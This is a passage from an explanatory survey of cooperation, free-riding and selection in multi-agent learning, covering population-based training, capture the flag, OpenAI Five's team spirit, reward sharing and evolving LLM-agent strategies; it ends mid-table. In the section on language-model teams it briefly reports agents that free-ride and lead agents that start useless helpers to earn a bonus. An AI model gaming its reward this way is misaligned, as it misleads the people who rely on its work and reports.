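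An agent in this system calculates how the incentives it gives the others will change their learning, and how that will affect its own return, then adjusts the incentives to increase that return. Yang and colleagues report a nearly optimal division of labour in Cleanup, although every agent was pursuing its own extrinsic reward. Learning incentives this way takes far less time than evolving a reward, but each agent needs a good model of how the others learn. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a similar calculation to adjust a single set of incentives for all agents, based on a central designer's objective.

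Agents may even learn to cooperate without any extra reward if they care enough about the future. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analysed a public-goods game in which defection damages the environment. The group multiplies contributions by *r*_A while the environment is healthy and by a smaller number, *r*_B, once it has degraded. If future rewards are discounted by a factor γ per round, full cooperation among *k* players is stable when

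k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

and γ(*r*_A − *r*_B) is at least 1. With *r*_A = 3 and *r*_B = 1.5, four players can sustain cooperation if γ is above 2/3, but five cannot at any discount.

The environment in Cleanup also deteriorates, and Wang and colleagues' agents discounted future rewards by only 1% per step, yet those without a reward network ended near zero. Part of the reason may be that each round of Geng and colleagues' game is a single choice between two actions that affects the environment in the next round. A player in Cleanup, by contrast, has to walk to the river, clean for some time and walk back before it can eat an apple that its work made possible.

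## What is copied and selected in population-based training

Wang and colleagues copied policies and reward networks in separate populations, each with its own kind of fitness. Calling both of them "selected" assumes a definition of selection that does not depend on genes. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, supplied one by reducing Darwin's argument to three conditions:

- **Variation:** The individuals in a population differ.
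- **Differences in fitness:** Different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
- **Inheritance:** Parents and offspring resemble each other in fitness.

A population that meets these conditions will evolve, whatever the mechanism of inheritance. Scarcity isn't necessary, since a bacterial strain that divides faster than another will make up a growing share of the population even when broth is plentiful. Lewontin described an experiment in which an enzyme copied RNA molecules in a test tube. With an inhibitor present, a mutant RNA doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1, so the mutant became more common. The conditions can also apply to whole populations, and to neural networks that a program copies at different rates.

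### Replicators and interactors

In 1980 the philosopher David Hull argued that biologists were using "unit of selection" for two different roles. *The Replicator in Retrospect* (Godfrey-Smith, 2000) quotes his definitions. A replicator passes on its structure largely intact when copied. An interactor interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, and its success or failure affects which replicators leave more copies. When birds eat the more visible moths, the moths are the interactors and their genes are the replicators.

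One entity can have both roles or only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) points out that a group can also be an interactor without having any adaptation of its own. Wynne-Edwards claimed that groups had such adaptations, and supporting that claim takes more evidence than showing that some groups do better than others.

Hull's roles leave room for borderline cases. If anything that reappears in each generation counts as a replicator, human thumbs are replicators. Godfrey-Smith thinks evolution can occur without replicators in Hull's strict sense, because offspring may resemble their parents without sharing any lasting unit with them. In a later book, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), he treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree, on a spectrum that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes as running from paradigm cases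 to marginal ones. A population is closer to a paradigm case if inheritance is reliable and success depends more on an individual's own features than on its circumstances. Both measures are useful for judging teams of learning agents.

### Compare, copy, perturb, continue

Population-based training began as a way to choose the settings of a learning algorithm, such as the learning rate, which determines how much each update changes the weights. The best settings often change during training, and trying many schedules one after another takes too long. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, trained many networks side by side instead:

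1. Each network starts with random weights and its own settings, and trains separately.
2. After a minimum amount of training, the program compares its score with those of other networks. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021), a variant of the method, calls this score fitness.
3. A network that does badly discards its weights and settings and copies those of a better one.
4. The program perturbs the copied settings, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2.
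5. The network continues training from the copied weights.

Jaderberg and colleagues tried several rules for steps 2 and 3. One compared two agents' last ten episodes and copied the better agent only if the difference passed a statistical test. Another ranked the whole population and had each agent in the bottom fifth copy a random agent from the top fifth. Selection can be very fast under this second rule. In a population of 40, a lineage that always holds the top places grows on average from one agent to eight in three rounds and fills the population in four more. This speed helps explain why populations of ten or fewer gave less reliable results, while 20 to 40 agents were enough for consistent gains.

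A toy problem shows why the method copies weights as well as settings. A network has two weights, both starting at 0.9, and its score is 1.2 minus the sum of their squares. Two workers train copies of this network, but one worker's settings let it reduce only the first weight, and the other's only the second. Alone, neither can score above 0.39 (1.2 − 0.81). If the worse worker copies the better one's weights every four steps, it can start with one weight already reduced and then reduce the other. With copying and small perturbations, the pair reached the maximum score of 1.2, and copying accounted for most of the gain.

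On 15 tasks in a 3D environment, the best agents from population-based training averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for the best of the same number of agents trained with random settings. On six small StarCraft II tasks, the score rose only from 36% to 39%. In tests on the 3D tasks, copying both weights and settings worked better than copying either alone.

### Inheriting what another agent learned

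In population-based training, an agent that copies another's weights inherits everything the other has learned so far, whereas a puppy does not inherit the tricks its mother learned. Computer scientists call this inheritance of learned traits Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

Copying an agent's weights makes some kinds of luck heritable. If an agent happens to find a hidden reward and learns how to reach it, its copies can reach it too, and Jaderberg and colleagues saw such discoveries spread quickly. An agent that merely had ten easy episodes passes on no such advantage, although the program may still copy it because its score is just as high.

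Learned free-riding is just as heritable. An agent that has learned to leave the cleaning to others passes on this behaviour in its weights, so its copies free-ride from their first step. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulated prey, by contrast, offspring inherited only a reward function and had to learn their behaviour themselves.

### Policies, checkpoints, settings and rewards

Policies meet all three of Lewontin's conditions because they differ, their scores affect how often the program copies them, and each copy starts out identical to the original. When an agent plays alone, its policy is the replicator and the whole agent is the interactor. Copies drift apart as they learn, so inheritance is less reliable if the program waits longer between comparisons.

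A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's weights. It no longer learns, but it is a replicator if the program starts new agents from it. If the program uses it only as an opponent, it leaves no descendants and is part of the other agents' environment.

Training settings affect an agent's play only through its learning, but the program copies them along with the agent's weights, so they are replicators in the way that a moth's genes are. A harmful setting can spread because it belongs to an agent with good weights, much as Santos and Szathmáry's altruistic gene spread with useful neighbours. Perturbation also has a slight downward bias. One increase and one decrease leave a setting at 1.2 × 0.8, or 96% of its old value, so a small part of any decline in the learning rate may come from the perturbation rule rather than selection.

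If the program always copies a reward function with a policy, the reward function has the same role as a setting. Wang and colleagues evolved their reward networks separately, so a reward network could spread without any particular policy.

For a team, the answers depend on whether it persists, whether new teams resemble old ones and whether the program copies teams whole.

### Capture the flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known experiment with teams. The researchers trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two each try to carry the other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Tagging an opponent sends that player back to their base.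 The agents saw only the screen and the game's points, and could not exchange messages.

A win or loss at the end of a game gives an agent little information about which of its 4,500 actions helped. Agents trained on this result alone learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent an internal reward with a separate weight for each of 13 events, such as the agent tagging an opponent or a teammate capturing the flag. The inner loop trained the agent to collect this reward, and the outer loop changed the weights according to how often the agent's team won.

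To set up a game, the program drew one agent at random, then three others that were likely to be of similar skill, and divided the four into teams at random. If the first agent would beat another five times out of six, that other agent was about a seventh as likely to be drawn as one equal in skill to the first.

The program periodically compared each agent with another. It estimated how likely a team of two copies of one agent was to beat a team of two copies of the other, and used a threshold of 70% to decide whether copying occurred. The published description doesn't make clear whether copying occurred above or below that threshold. The losing agent copied the other's policy, internal reward and settings. Each inherited reward weight then had a 5% chance of changing by 20%, as did most settings, and the agent played at least 1,000 games before it could change again.

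Training lasted about 450,000 games. Agents at first assigned a high reward to picking up the opponents' flag, then reduced it. The reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing team's capture both doubled. Agents often followed a teammate midway through training but later mostly stopped, and they defended their home base more often towards the end.

Pairs of trained agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans, on maps that neither had seen. After six hours of practice, two professional game testers found a way to beat the agents consistently on one fixed map. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time. Some of the agents' advantage came from accurate tagging, but they still won more often than humans after the researchers reduced their accuracy to a human level.

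The researchers also tested how well two copies of an agent worked together in a version without opponents:

| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Trained against itself, standard points as reward | 9 |
| Trained in a population, standard points as reward | 14 |
| Trained in a population, evolved reward | 23 |
| The same, with a network that works at two speeds | 37 |

Evolving the reward therefore raised the score from 14 to 23. The rise from 9 to 14 is harder to interpret, because training in a population added both copying and a variety of teammates.

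### Teams that win but leave no copies

A capture-the-flag team lasts five minutes. Its two members win or lose together, and the result affects which agents the program later copies, so the team is an interactor. It is not a replicator, because the program never copies a pair, and the next team comes from the whole population and need not resemble any earlier one. The agents and their internal rewards are replicators. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such teams form from a common migrant pool, unlike Wade's beetle groups.

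The teams are marginal even as interactors. An agent's rating depends on many games, so no single pair has much effect on what the program copies.

The rating has to turn team results into individual scores. Jaderberg and colleagues assumed that a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings, and calculated the chance of winning as

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where *D* is the difference between the two teams' ratings. For a 70% chance, *D* must be about 147 points. In a contest between pairs of copies, each copy needs a lead of only half that, about 74 points. The hypothetical clone teams therefore do not test how well an agent works with itself. The calculation just doubles the gap between two individual ratings, which come from games with other teammates.

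This can mislead when agents specialise. Suppose a population has equal numbers of attackers and defenders. A team with one of each has a strength of 1,200, while a team of two attackers or two defenders has a strength of 800. With random partners, both types average 1,000 per team, so each is rated about 500. A rare generalist forms a team of strength 900 with either type, so it is rated about 400. The formula then gives two attackers a 76% chance of beating two generalists. If two generalists also have a strength of 900, the attackers' real chance is 36%. The program would copy the attacker over the generalist, which is reasonable if agents will keep playing with random partners but not if they will play with copies of themselves.

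### Rating noise and free-riders

Suppose one agent is rated 74 points above its teammate and both opponents, who all have the same rating. Its team wins about 60% of games, against 50% for an average team. After ten games, the standard error of the team's win rate is 16 percentage points, which is larger than the agent's effect of about 10 percentage points. The effect reaches twice the standard error after about 90 games.

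Changing teammates makes it possible to work out how much each agent contributes. If a strong and a weak agent always play together, their results determine only the sum of their ratings, and the weak agent benefits from the strong one's play indefinitely. When they play with others, teams with the weak agent win less often than expected from their other members' ratings, and its rating falls. Its teammates' ratings also fall at first, because each result counts equally for both members. Choosing agents of similar skill for each match limits this effect, because a strong agent then seldom has a very weak partner.

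The public-goods game with ten members shows what scoring by team result does to free-riding. The table gives the change in an agent's expected score if it contributes, and for clones the change if all ten do:

| Score that determines copying | Random teammates | Clones |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own payoff | −0.5 | +4 |
| The team's average payoff | +0.4 | +4 |

When teammates are assigned at random, selecting agents on their own payoffs favours free-riders, as it does in biological groups that form at random. But an algorithm can give every member of a team the same score, so a free-rider cannot outscore the teammates it exploits. Selection within teams then stops, and contributing is no longer altruism in the sense used here, because it raises the score that determines whether the agent is copied.

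The gain is only a tenth as large as it is for clones. As in cooperative coevolution, noise from the teammates' choices can hide it in a single game, so the program has to average over several games with new teammates.

Assigning teammates at random also has the drawback of breaking up pairs that work unusually well together, as regrouping did in the robot and ant experiments. It favours agents that can work with almost anyone, which suited capture the flag because the researchers wanted agents that could join unfamiliar teammates, including humans.

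The capture-the-flag agents had nearly the arrangement that Wang and colleagues left untested, since each had its own internal reward and the program evaluated it by team results. Their success shows that members can learn useful teamwork without sharing a reward function. The arrangement might still fail in Cleanup, because capture the flag, unlike Cleanup, has no payoff that a player can keep for itself at its team's expense. The game's standard scoring already gave a player 5 points for a teammate's capture and 6 for its own.

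### Leagues of past agents

A population of current agents can forget how to beat old strategies. If all the agents learn to stop an early attack, they may abandon that attack and then lose the defence against it, which makes the attack effective again. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of maintaining diversity as a limitation of their method.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II in 2019, used a league to prevent this. The training program periodically saved frozen checkpoints of its learning agents as opponents. The main agents kept playing against these checkpoints, more often against the ones that were hard to beat. Other agents trained to find the main agents' weaknesses.

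A checkpoint in such a league lasts much longer than a capture-the-flag team, and it can affect what the current agents learn for the rest of training without leaving any descendants. The main agents improved through their own learning rather than by copying better rivals, so selection in Lewontin's sense had a much smaller role than in population-based training.

StarCraft II matches in the league were one against one, so no agent could benefit from a teammate's play. In a team game, a designer would have to decide whether to save agents separately or in the teams they had trained with. Saving a team keeps that partnership available as an opponent, while agents saved separately can also be used as teammates for training other agents.

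### Copying whole teams

A team becomes a replicator as well as an interactor if the program copies all its members together. The method in *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) comes close because it breeds from complete teams. This is selection in the MLS2 sense. It preserves partnerships that random regrouping would destroy, but it also copies any free-rider in a winning team. Selection can remove that free-rider only if another team does better without it.

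Recombination makes teams less reliable replicators. Peng and colleagues (2025) periodically recombined the best teams in their traffic experiment. Suppose a new team has four places and fills each with the matching agent from one of two parent teams, chosen at random. Any two agents from the same parent both enter the new team a quarter of the time, and the new team is a complete copy of either parent one time in eight. The agents are then better replicators than the team, as in Dawkins's argument about bodies and genes.

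Dixit and Tumer's 2026 method goes further in this direction by archiving the members of good teams separately. As in capture the flag, the team is the interactor and the agent persists. But a weak agent can enter the archive by being on a single good team, whereas a capture-the-flag rating depends on results with many partners. Testing archived agents with several new sets of teammates would expose more of the weak ones, but it would require more evaluations.

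Selecting whole teams also does not determine what each member learns between selections. Training members on individual rewards worked well in cooperative tasks in *Multi-Agent Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning Based on Cooperative Games* (2025). In a social dilemma, however, such rewards could teach members to free-ride, and if the program copies their learned weights, the next generation of teams would start with that habit.

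## Mixing individual and team reward during learning

To keep team members from learning to free-ride, a designer can change the reward that they learn from. The simplest way is to mix each agent's own payoff with its team's average:

mixed reward = (1 − τ) × own payoff + τ × team average

The team-reward weight τ (tau) runs from 0, where each agent learns only from its own payoff, to 1, where all members learn from the same reward.

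### How much sharing the public-goods game needs

In the public-goods game, a member pays *c* to create *b*, which all *n* members share. This changes the contributor's own payoff by *b*/*n* − *c* and the team's average by (*b* − *c*)/*n*. Contributing therefore raises the mixed reward if

(1 − τ)(b/n − c) + τ(b − c)/n > 0

With *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and *n* = 10, contributing changes the agent's own reward by −0.5 and the team's average reward by +0.4, so the weight on team reward, τ, must be above 5/9 for contributing to raise the mixed reward. At τ = 5/9, a point for a teammate counts one-ninth as much as a point for the agent itself. Hamilton's rule gives the same threshold of 1/9 for relatedness, because the contributor loses a net 0.5 and the other nine members gain 4.5 in total.

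Solving for τ gives the general threshold:

τ > (nc − b) / ((n − 1)c)

If *b* stays at 5, larger teams need more sharing, because each member's part of the benefit shrinks. A team of four needs none, since a contributor there gives up 1 and gets back 1.25. If *b* grew with the team so that each member always received 0.5, the threshold would fall only slightly, from 5/9 towards 1/2.

### The cost of a high weight

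Individual rewards create social dilemmas but are easier to learn from, as Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) note in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*. A high τ makes credit assignment harder because each agent's reward then depends more on its teammates' results.

A simple model shows the size of this cost. Suppose luck also affects every agent's payoff, independently and by the same amount. An agent is learning a skill that raises only its own payoff, such as picking apples faster. The table shows how many episodes it needs to detect the improvement, as a multiple of what it would need at τ = 0, with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1:

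| Team size | Lowest τ at which contributing pays | Episodes at that τ | Episodes at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.20 | 1.01 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 4.6 | 100 |

When the weight on team reward, τ, is just above the threshold, contributing raises the agent's mixed reward only slightly. In a team of ten, it adds 0.04 at τ = 0.6 and 0.4 at τ = 1. A higher weight makes it easier for the agent to learn that contributing increases its reward, but makes individual skills harder to learn.

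### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

OpenAI raised the weight τ, which it called "team spirit", while training OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. Each side in Dota 2 has five characters, called heroes. A win gave 5 points to every hero on the team, but gold and experience gave points only to the hero that gained them (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). OpenAI then used the formula above to mix the heroes' rewards.

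OpenAI raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1.0 during training. At 0.3, a hero that earned a point kept 0.76 and each teammate received 0.06. At 1.0, each of the five heroes received 0.2. OpenAI ultimately wanted the heroes to act for the team's success, but found that a lower setting reduced noise early in training, which gave each hero a clearer signal for learning to fight.

In a second training run, team spirit stayed at 0.3 for about 13 days and then rose to 0.8 over a day or two. OpenAI had planned to raise it to 1.0, but the agents matched the original system's skill before that, so full sharing was apparently unnecessary for that level of play. OpenAI also changed other settings in this run and did not claim that its schedule was the best.

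All five heroes used copies of the same network, but identical agents can still need a shared reward. Clone robots evolved to cooperate even when the program scored them individually. Reinforcement learning, however, usually credits each copy's actions only with that copy's own reward. If ten copies of one network learned the public-goods game at τ = 0, contributing would lower each copy's own reward by 0.5, and the network would learn to free-ride.

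### Weights for self, team and population

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, divided a population into teams and gave every agent three weights, adding up to 1, for its own payoff, its team's average payoff and the whole population's average payoff.

In one experiment, 25 agents in five equal teams played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. An agent that cooperated lost 1 point and gave its partner 5, and agents could see which team their partner belonged to. Agents that learned only from their own payoffs soon defected against everyone. When they learned only from their team's average, they cooperated with teammates, as expected, but nearly all of them also cooperated with outsiders, losing their team 1 point each time. Radke and colleagues suggest that the strong positive feedback from meeting teammates encouraged agents to cooperate with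 everyone. If so, this result came from how the agents learned, not from their incentives, and another algorithm might not reproduce it.

The second experiment used Cleanup, the game in which somebody has to clean a river before apples can grow. Six agents formed three teams of two. Radke and colleagues tried 21 combinations of weights, in steps of 0.2, with eight training runs each. These are four of them:

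| Own payoff | Team | Population | Mean reward | Typical division of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 | Four clean, two pick |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 | Two clean, four pick |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 | Two clean, four pick |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 | Fewer than two full-time cleaners |

Compared with full sharing, a small weight on the agent's own payoff raised the mean reward by 33%, while agents that learned only from their own payoffs did worst. With full sharing, every agent would have gained if two of the four cleaners had started picking apples, so the incentives were right, but the agents failed to discover this. An apple was worth only 1/6 of a point to each agent, including the one that picked it. With a weight of 0.2 on the agent's own payoff and 0.8 on the shared payoff, an apple was worth 1/3 to the picker and 0.13 to each of the others, which drew two more agents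 to the apples.

### Mixing in a preferred way of working

The individual part of the reward can also reflect how an agent prefers to do the task, rather than its payoff. In *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020) gave agents a shared task and a private reward for doing it in a preferred way. They derived how much weight the shared reward needs to leave agents no reason to abandon the best joint action. If deviating would raise an agent's private reward by 2 and lower the shared reward by 3, the weight must be above 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4.

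One test of mixing individual and shared reward used four predators that had to surround one prey on a 10 × 10 grid. A search program tried 34 combinations of weights, each in a separate training run. In the best combination, the four predators' weights on the shared reward were only 0.15, 0.09, 0.19 and 0.35. They caught the prey in 17.68 steps on average, less than half as many as the strongest baseline needed. In a second task, four agents each played one note of a chord, and only 48 of 20,736 combinations of notes were valid. The best weights on the shared reward there ranged from 0.49 to 0.98, and the agents scored more than three times as well as agents with only the shared reward.

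These gains do not show that selfishness itself helps, because the individual reward carried useful knowledge. Three of the four preferences in the hunting task came from strategies that could already catch the prey, and the agents started by imitating their preferred strategy. However, Durugkar and colleagues found that an intermediate mix beat full weight on the shared reward even when the preferred strategy was to move at random, though performance was lower overall.

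### The least sharing that resolves a dilemma

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, ask how much of its reward an agent can keep and still have an incentive to cooperate. In the simplest version of their scheme, each agent commits to keeping a share *s* of its payoff and dividing the rest equally among the others. These transfers are real, so they change each agent's final payoff as well as the reward it learns from. In a group of ten, keeping a tenth is equivalent to τ = 1. In the public-goods game, an agent gains by contributing if *s* is below *b*/(*nc*), so in a group of ten with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, each agent can keep almost half its payoff.

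Willis and colleagues define the self-interest level as the largest share of its own reward that a player can keep while cooperation remains its best choice, whatever the others do. A high level means the dilemma is easy to resolve. If a cooperator gives up 1 and the other players receive 3 between them, the level is 3/4 with two players, 3/5 with three and 1/4 with ten.

But equal sharing can make players give away more reward than necessary. Suppose the ten players sit in a ring and each one's cooperation benefits only one neighbour. If they share equally, each can still keep only 1/4 of its own reward. But if each player gives a quarter of its reward to the one player whose cooperation benefits it, everyone can keep 3/4, however large the ring. Rosseau and colleagues also let the weight differ from pair to pair, but they set it by genetic similarity, so an agent can have a stake in the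 rewards of two others that have no stake in each other's.

Willis and colleagues wrote a program that finds the best pattern of transfers for any such game. In their test, its running time roughly tripled with each extra player and reached 86 seconds for 17 players, so it is practical only for small groups.

### Measuring the level with learning agents

Cleanup and Harvest are too complex to solve this way. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the two games' self-interest levels by training seven agents with separate networks. The agents initially learned from their own payoffs, first alone and then in growing groups. In Harvest, the apple supply collapsed once there were five or more players. The researchers then gradually lowered the share of their own payoffs that agents kept, to find the share at which selfish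 agents changed their behaviour.

| Share kept | Total reward in Harvest | Total reward in Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 295 | 3,646 |
| 29% | 540 | 4,173 |
| 25% | 510 | 4,613 |
| 22% | 524 | 4,289 |

The estimated levels are 29% for Harvest and 25% for Cleanup, equivalent to τ values of about 0.82 and 0.88. Each figure averages only five training runs, so the exact levels are uncertain. In Cleanup, players at first cleaned the river until apples appeared and then left. After training with sharing, one player in a recorded run cleaned full-time and picked no apples, but received a share of the others' harvest.

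The threshold also depends on the agents' earlier training. Agents that had previously played only alone had no selfish habits from group play to unlearn, and they learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more than these shares, although more slowly.

Sharing reward does not solve every problem. In Harvest, seven agents with an equal stake in the total still collected less than one agent playing alone, because they could not coordinate. In a third game, about mushrooms, sharing slightly lowered the total. The mushrooms that helped everyone also benefited the agent that ate them, through later growth, so the game was less of a social dilemma than it had appeared. Agents that started in a full group did not discover this, because the benefit came so much later, but agents trained in growing groups did. Sharing was tested on agents trained in growing groups, so there was little conflict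 left for it to resolve.

Researchers can now vary the reward across many games without changing the games. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) provides 20 environments for agents with partly shared interests, some based on real relationships such as the Renault–Nissan alliance. Each environment can give agents a private reward, a cooperative reward or a mixture called the integrated reward. Pant and Yu trained 16 learning algorithms on every combination of environment and reward, with seven runs each. For several algorithms, training failed numerically under some rewards but not others, so a difference in results between two rewards may partly reflect the algorithm.

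### Language-model teams with a common reward

Designers of language-model teams face the same choice. In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), each agent learns from a weighted team reward plus a local reward for its own role. For example, when one model writes a program and another writes tests for it, the team reward is the share of a trusted set of tests that the program passes.

When members receive only a common reward, some stop contributing. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists this as one of five recurring failures, with one agent doing almost nothing and receiving the same credit as the rest. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) calls such agents lazy and describes them as a persistent problem in both older and newer systems.

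A lazy agent free-rides in the sense used here, but it may do so without gaining at the team's expense. If all members receive the same reward and effort carries no penalty, an agent gains whenever it helps the team. It may still learn to do nothing because its early attempts lower the team's reward. Suppose one model answers 70% of questions correctly alone, and a weaker partner's first suggestions lower this to 65%. The partner then learns to stay silent, even if with practice it could have raised the team to 80%. Raising τ cannot fix this, because τ is already 1 when all members receive the same reward.

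One remedy is to estimate each agent's contribution, as difference evaluations do. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* describes methods that measure how one agent's message changes later decisions, for instance by regenerating the message or hiding it from the other agents.

The value of such estimates depends on team size. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports that an estimate based on removing an agent had 41% of the shared reward's noise in teams of three, 15% in teams of six and 9% in teams of nine. In three-agent teams, a less noisy signal did not improve training. In nine-agent teams, agents trained on an individual credit signal beat identical copies trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons.

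Extra individual rewards can also create new ways to cheat. The survey describes lead agents that receive a bonus for dividing up work and respond by starting helpers that do nothing useful.

A common reward does not always produce lazy agents. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system that trains every agent on one collective reward, with no individual credit, and lets the agents develop their own roles. Most other designers train only the planning agent or estimate each agent's contribution. *Avalon-M1* also cites older results from the video game StarCraft, where agents that shared one set of weights and learned only from the team's reward performed as well as agents trained with more elaborate methods of assigning credit.

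### Who sets the weight, and whether agents would keep it

Mixing rewards requires every member's payoff throughout training, while selection in an outer loop requires only a score for each agent or team at the end of a trial. But because mixing acts directly on learning, it can prevent free-riding habits that an outer loop would otherwise have to remove later.

In OpenAI Five, the designers set the weight between individual and team reward and controlled every member of the team. Durugkar and colleagues used a search program to choose the weight, scoring each mixture by the team's performance. Radke and colleagues suggest adjusting the weights during training, either centrally or separately for each agent. *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023) develops a self-tuning version of their model.

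A program could also evolve τ, copying and perturbing it like any other training setting. The reward networks that Wang and colleagues evolved were a more flexible form of the same idea. Whether a high τ survives depends on the score that determines copying. Suppose nine agents in a team of ten have τ = 0.6 and learn to contribute, while a mutant with τ = 0.5 learns not to. The contributors each get a payoff of 13.5 and the mutant gets 14.5. If the program scores each agent on its own payoff, weights below 5/9 spread, and once all the agents have them, everyone gets 10. If it scores each agent on its team's average payoff, contributing raises the score by 0.4 and high weights can spread.

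When agents have different owners, a self-interested agent has no reason to adopt a reward that makes it act against its own payoff. Willis and colleagues chose real transfers for this reason. If all ten members of the public-goods game keep 40% of their payoffs, a contributor ends up 0.1 better off, even when scored individually. But a member that withdrew, kept its whole payoff and still received the others' transfers would lose 0.2 by contributing, so it would stop contributing. The transfers therefore have to be binding. Even then, an agent may refuse to sign if it expects the others to cooperate anyway. To enforce such agreements, Willis and colleagues suggest legal contracts, blockchain contracts that execute automatically, or programs that play on the agents' behalf and can inspect one another before playing.

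## Selection among language-model agents

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights and on its prompt, the written instructions it receives. An outer loop can therefore copy text without changing the weights. Each agent's strategy is written as a prompt or a short program. The agents play a game, their payoffs determine which strategies survive, and the language model mutates the survivors by rewriting their text. These texts meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution. An earlier paper, *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior* (2023), used personality descriptions as genes, which a language model mutated and turned into behaviour.

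### A donation game with inherited advice

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and meet in random pairs for 12 rounds. One member of each pair can give away some of its units, and the other receives twice that amount. The donor will not meet this partner again, but it sees what the partner gave last time and what earlier players in the chain gave before that, so it can choose to give only to partners who have been generous.

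After the game, the six agents with the most units survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then write their own strategies. Each agent is scored on its own earnings, and the survivors pass on written advice. All twelve agents form one group, so there is no competition between groups.

Vallinder and Hughes ran five simulations of ten generations each with three models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average earnings rose strongly in three runs. Agents in those runs donated at least 50% on average in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. With GPT-4o, earnings fell in every run, and with Gemini 1.5 Flash they rose in some runs and then crashed. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems, but the experiment still shows that one selection rule can produce opposite results with different models.

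Selection within a single group should favour whoever gives least, unless donors withhold units from stingy partners. Selection favoured the more generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run and in two of the best GPT-4o run. But Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that Claude may simply have made strategies more generous each time it rewrote them, whichever agents survived.

### Selection or the model's own rewriting

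A control without selection can measure this bias. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. They all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. Each earned 100 units per answer. In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units, and in another each token (a word or part of a word) an agent wrote cost 1 unit. The program replaced bankrupt agents with new ones whose prompts were mutated copies of prompts from the five most profitable agents. In the control, it removed two agents at random each round and copied random survivors.

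| | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% |
| No selection | 38% | 67% |

The rise without selection was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it was half as large as the rise in the market with fines. Without the control, a reader might have attributed the whole improvement to selection.

The token market also changed how accurate the answers were, although payments did not depend on accuracy. An agent that wrote 309 tokens, the average at the start, lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Agents that wrote shorter answers survived, and those answers were usually wrong. Nobody had told the agents about the payments or given them feedback, so they could not have planned this. Each agent was scored on its own profit, and there were no groups and no social dilemma. But selection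 could change cooperation in the same indirect way if cooperation tended to accompany some other trait under selection.

### Users who switch to better-paid agents

People who use AI agents may also select among them by abandoning those that serve them badly. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 such users. Six language models wrote strategies with either a "collective" or an "exploitative" attitude, then turned them into code. The programs could play without consulting the model again, which made large populations practical to simulate and let the researchers inspect a strategy before anyone used it.

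Each user starts with one of the twelve combinations of model and attitude, and receives a matching program. The simulation then repeats these steps:

1. Users play in random groups of 4 or 64 until each has played four games.
2. The 64 users with the highest payoffs keep their programs.
3. Every other user copies someone's model and attitude, with a probability proportional to that person's payoff. The copied choice mutates 10% of the time, and the user receives a new program that matches it.
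4. The run ends when one combination has 75% of the users, or after 200 generations.

Users are scored on their own payoffs, and their choices of model and attitude are copied. New groups form for each game and leave no daughter groups.

There were three games, each lasting 20 rounds. In the public-goods game, the group doubled all contributions and shared them equally. In the collective-risk game, every player received 2 units if at least half the group contributed. In the fishery, players could take a modest or a double share of a stock that grew back. Willis and colleagues ran each combination of game and group size 100 times. Welfare below is the share of the gap between the worst and best possible totals that the final generation achieved:

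| Game | Most common attitude, groups of 4 | Welfare | Most common attitude, groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
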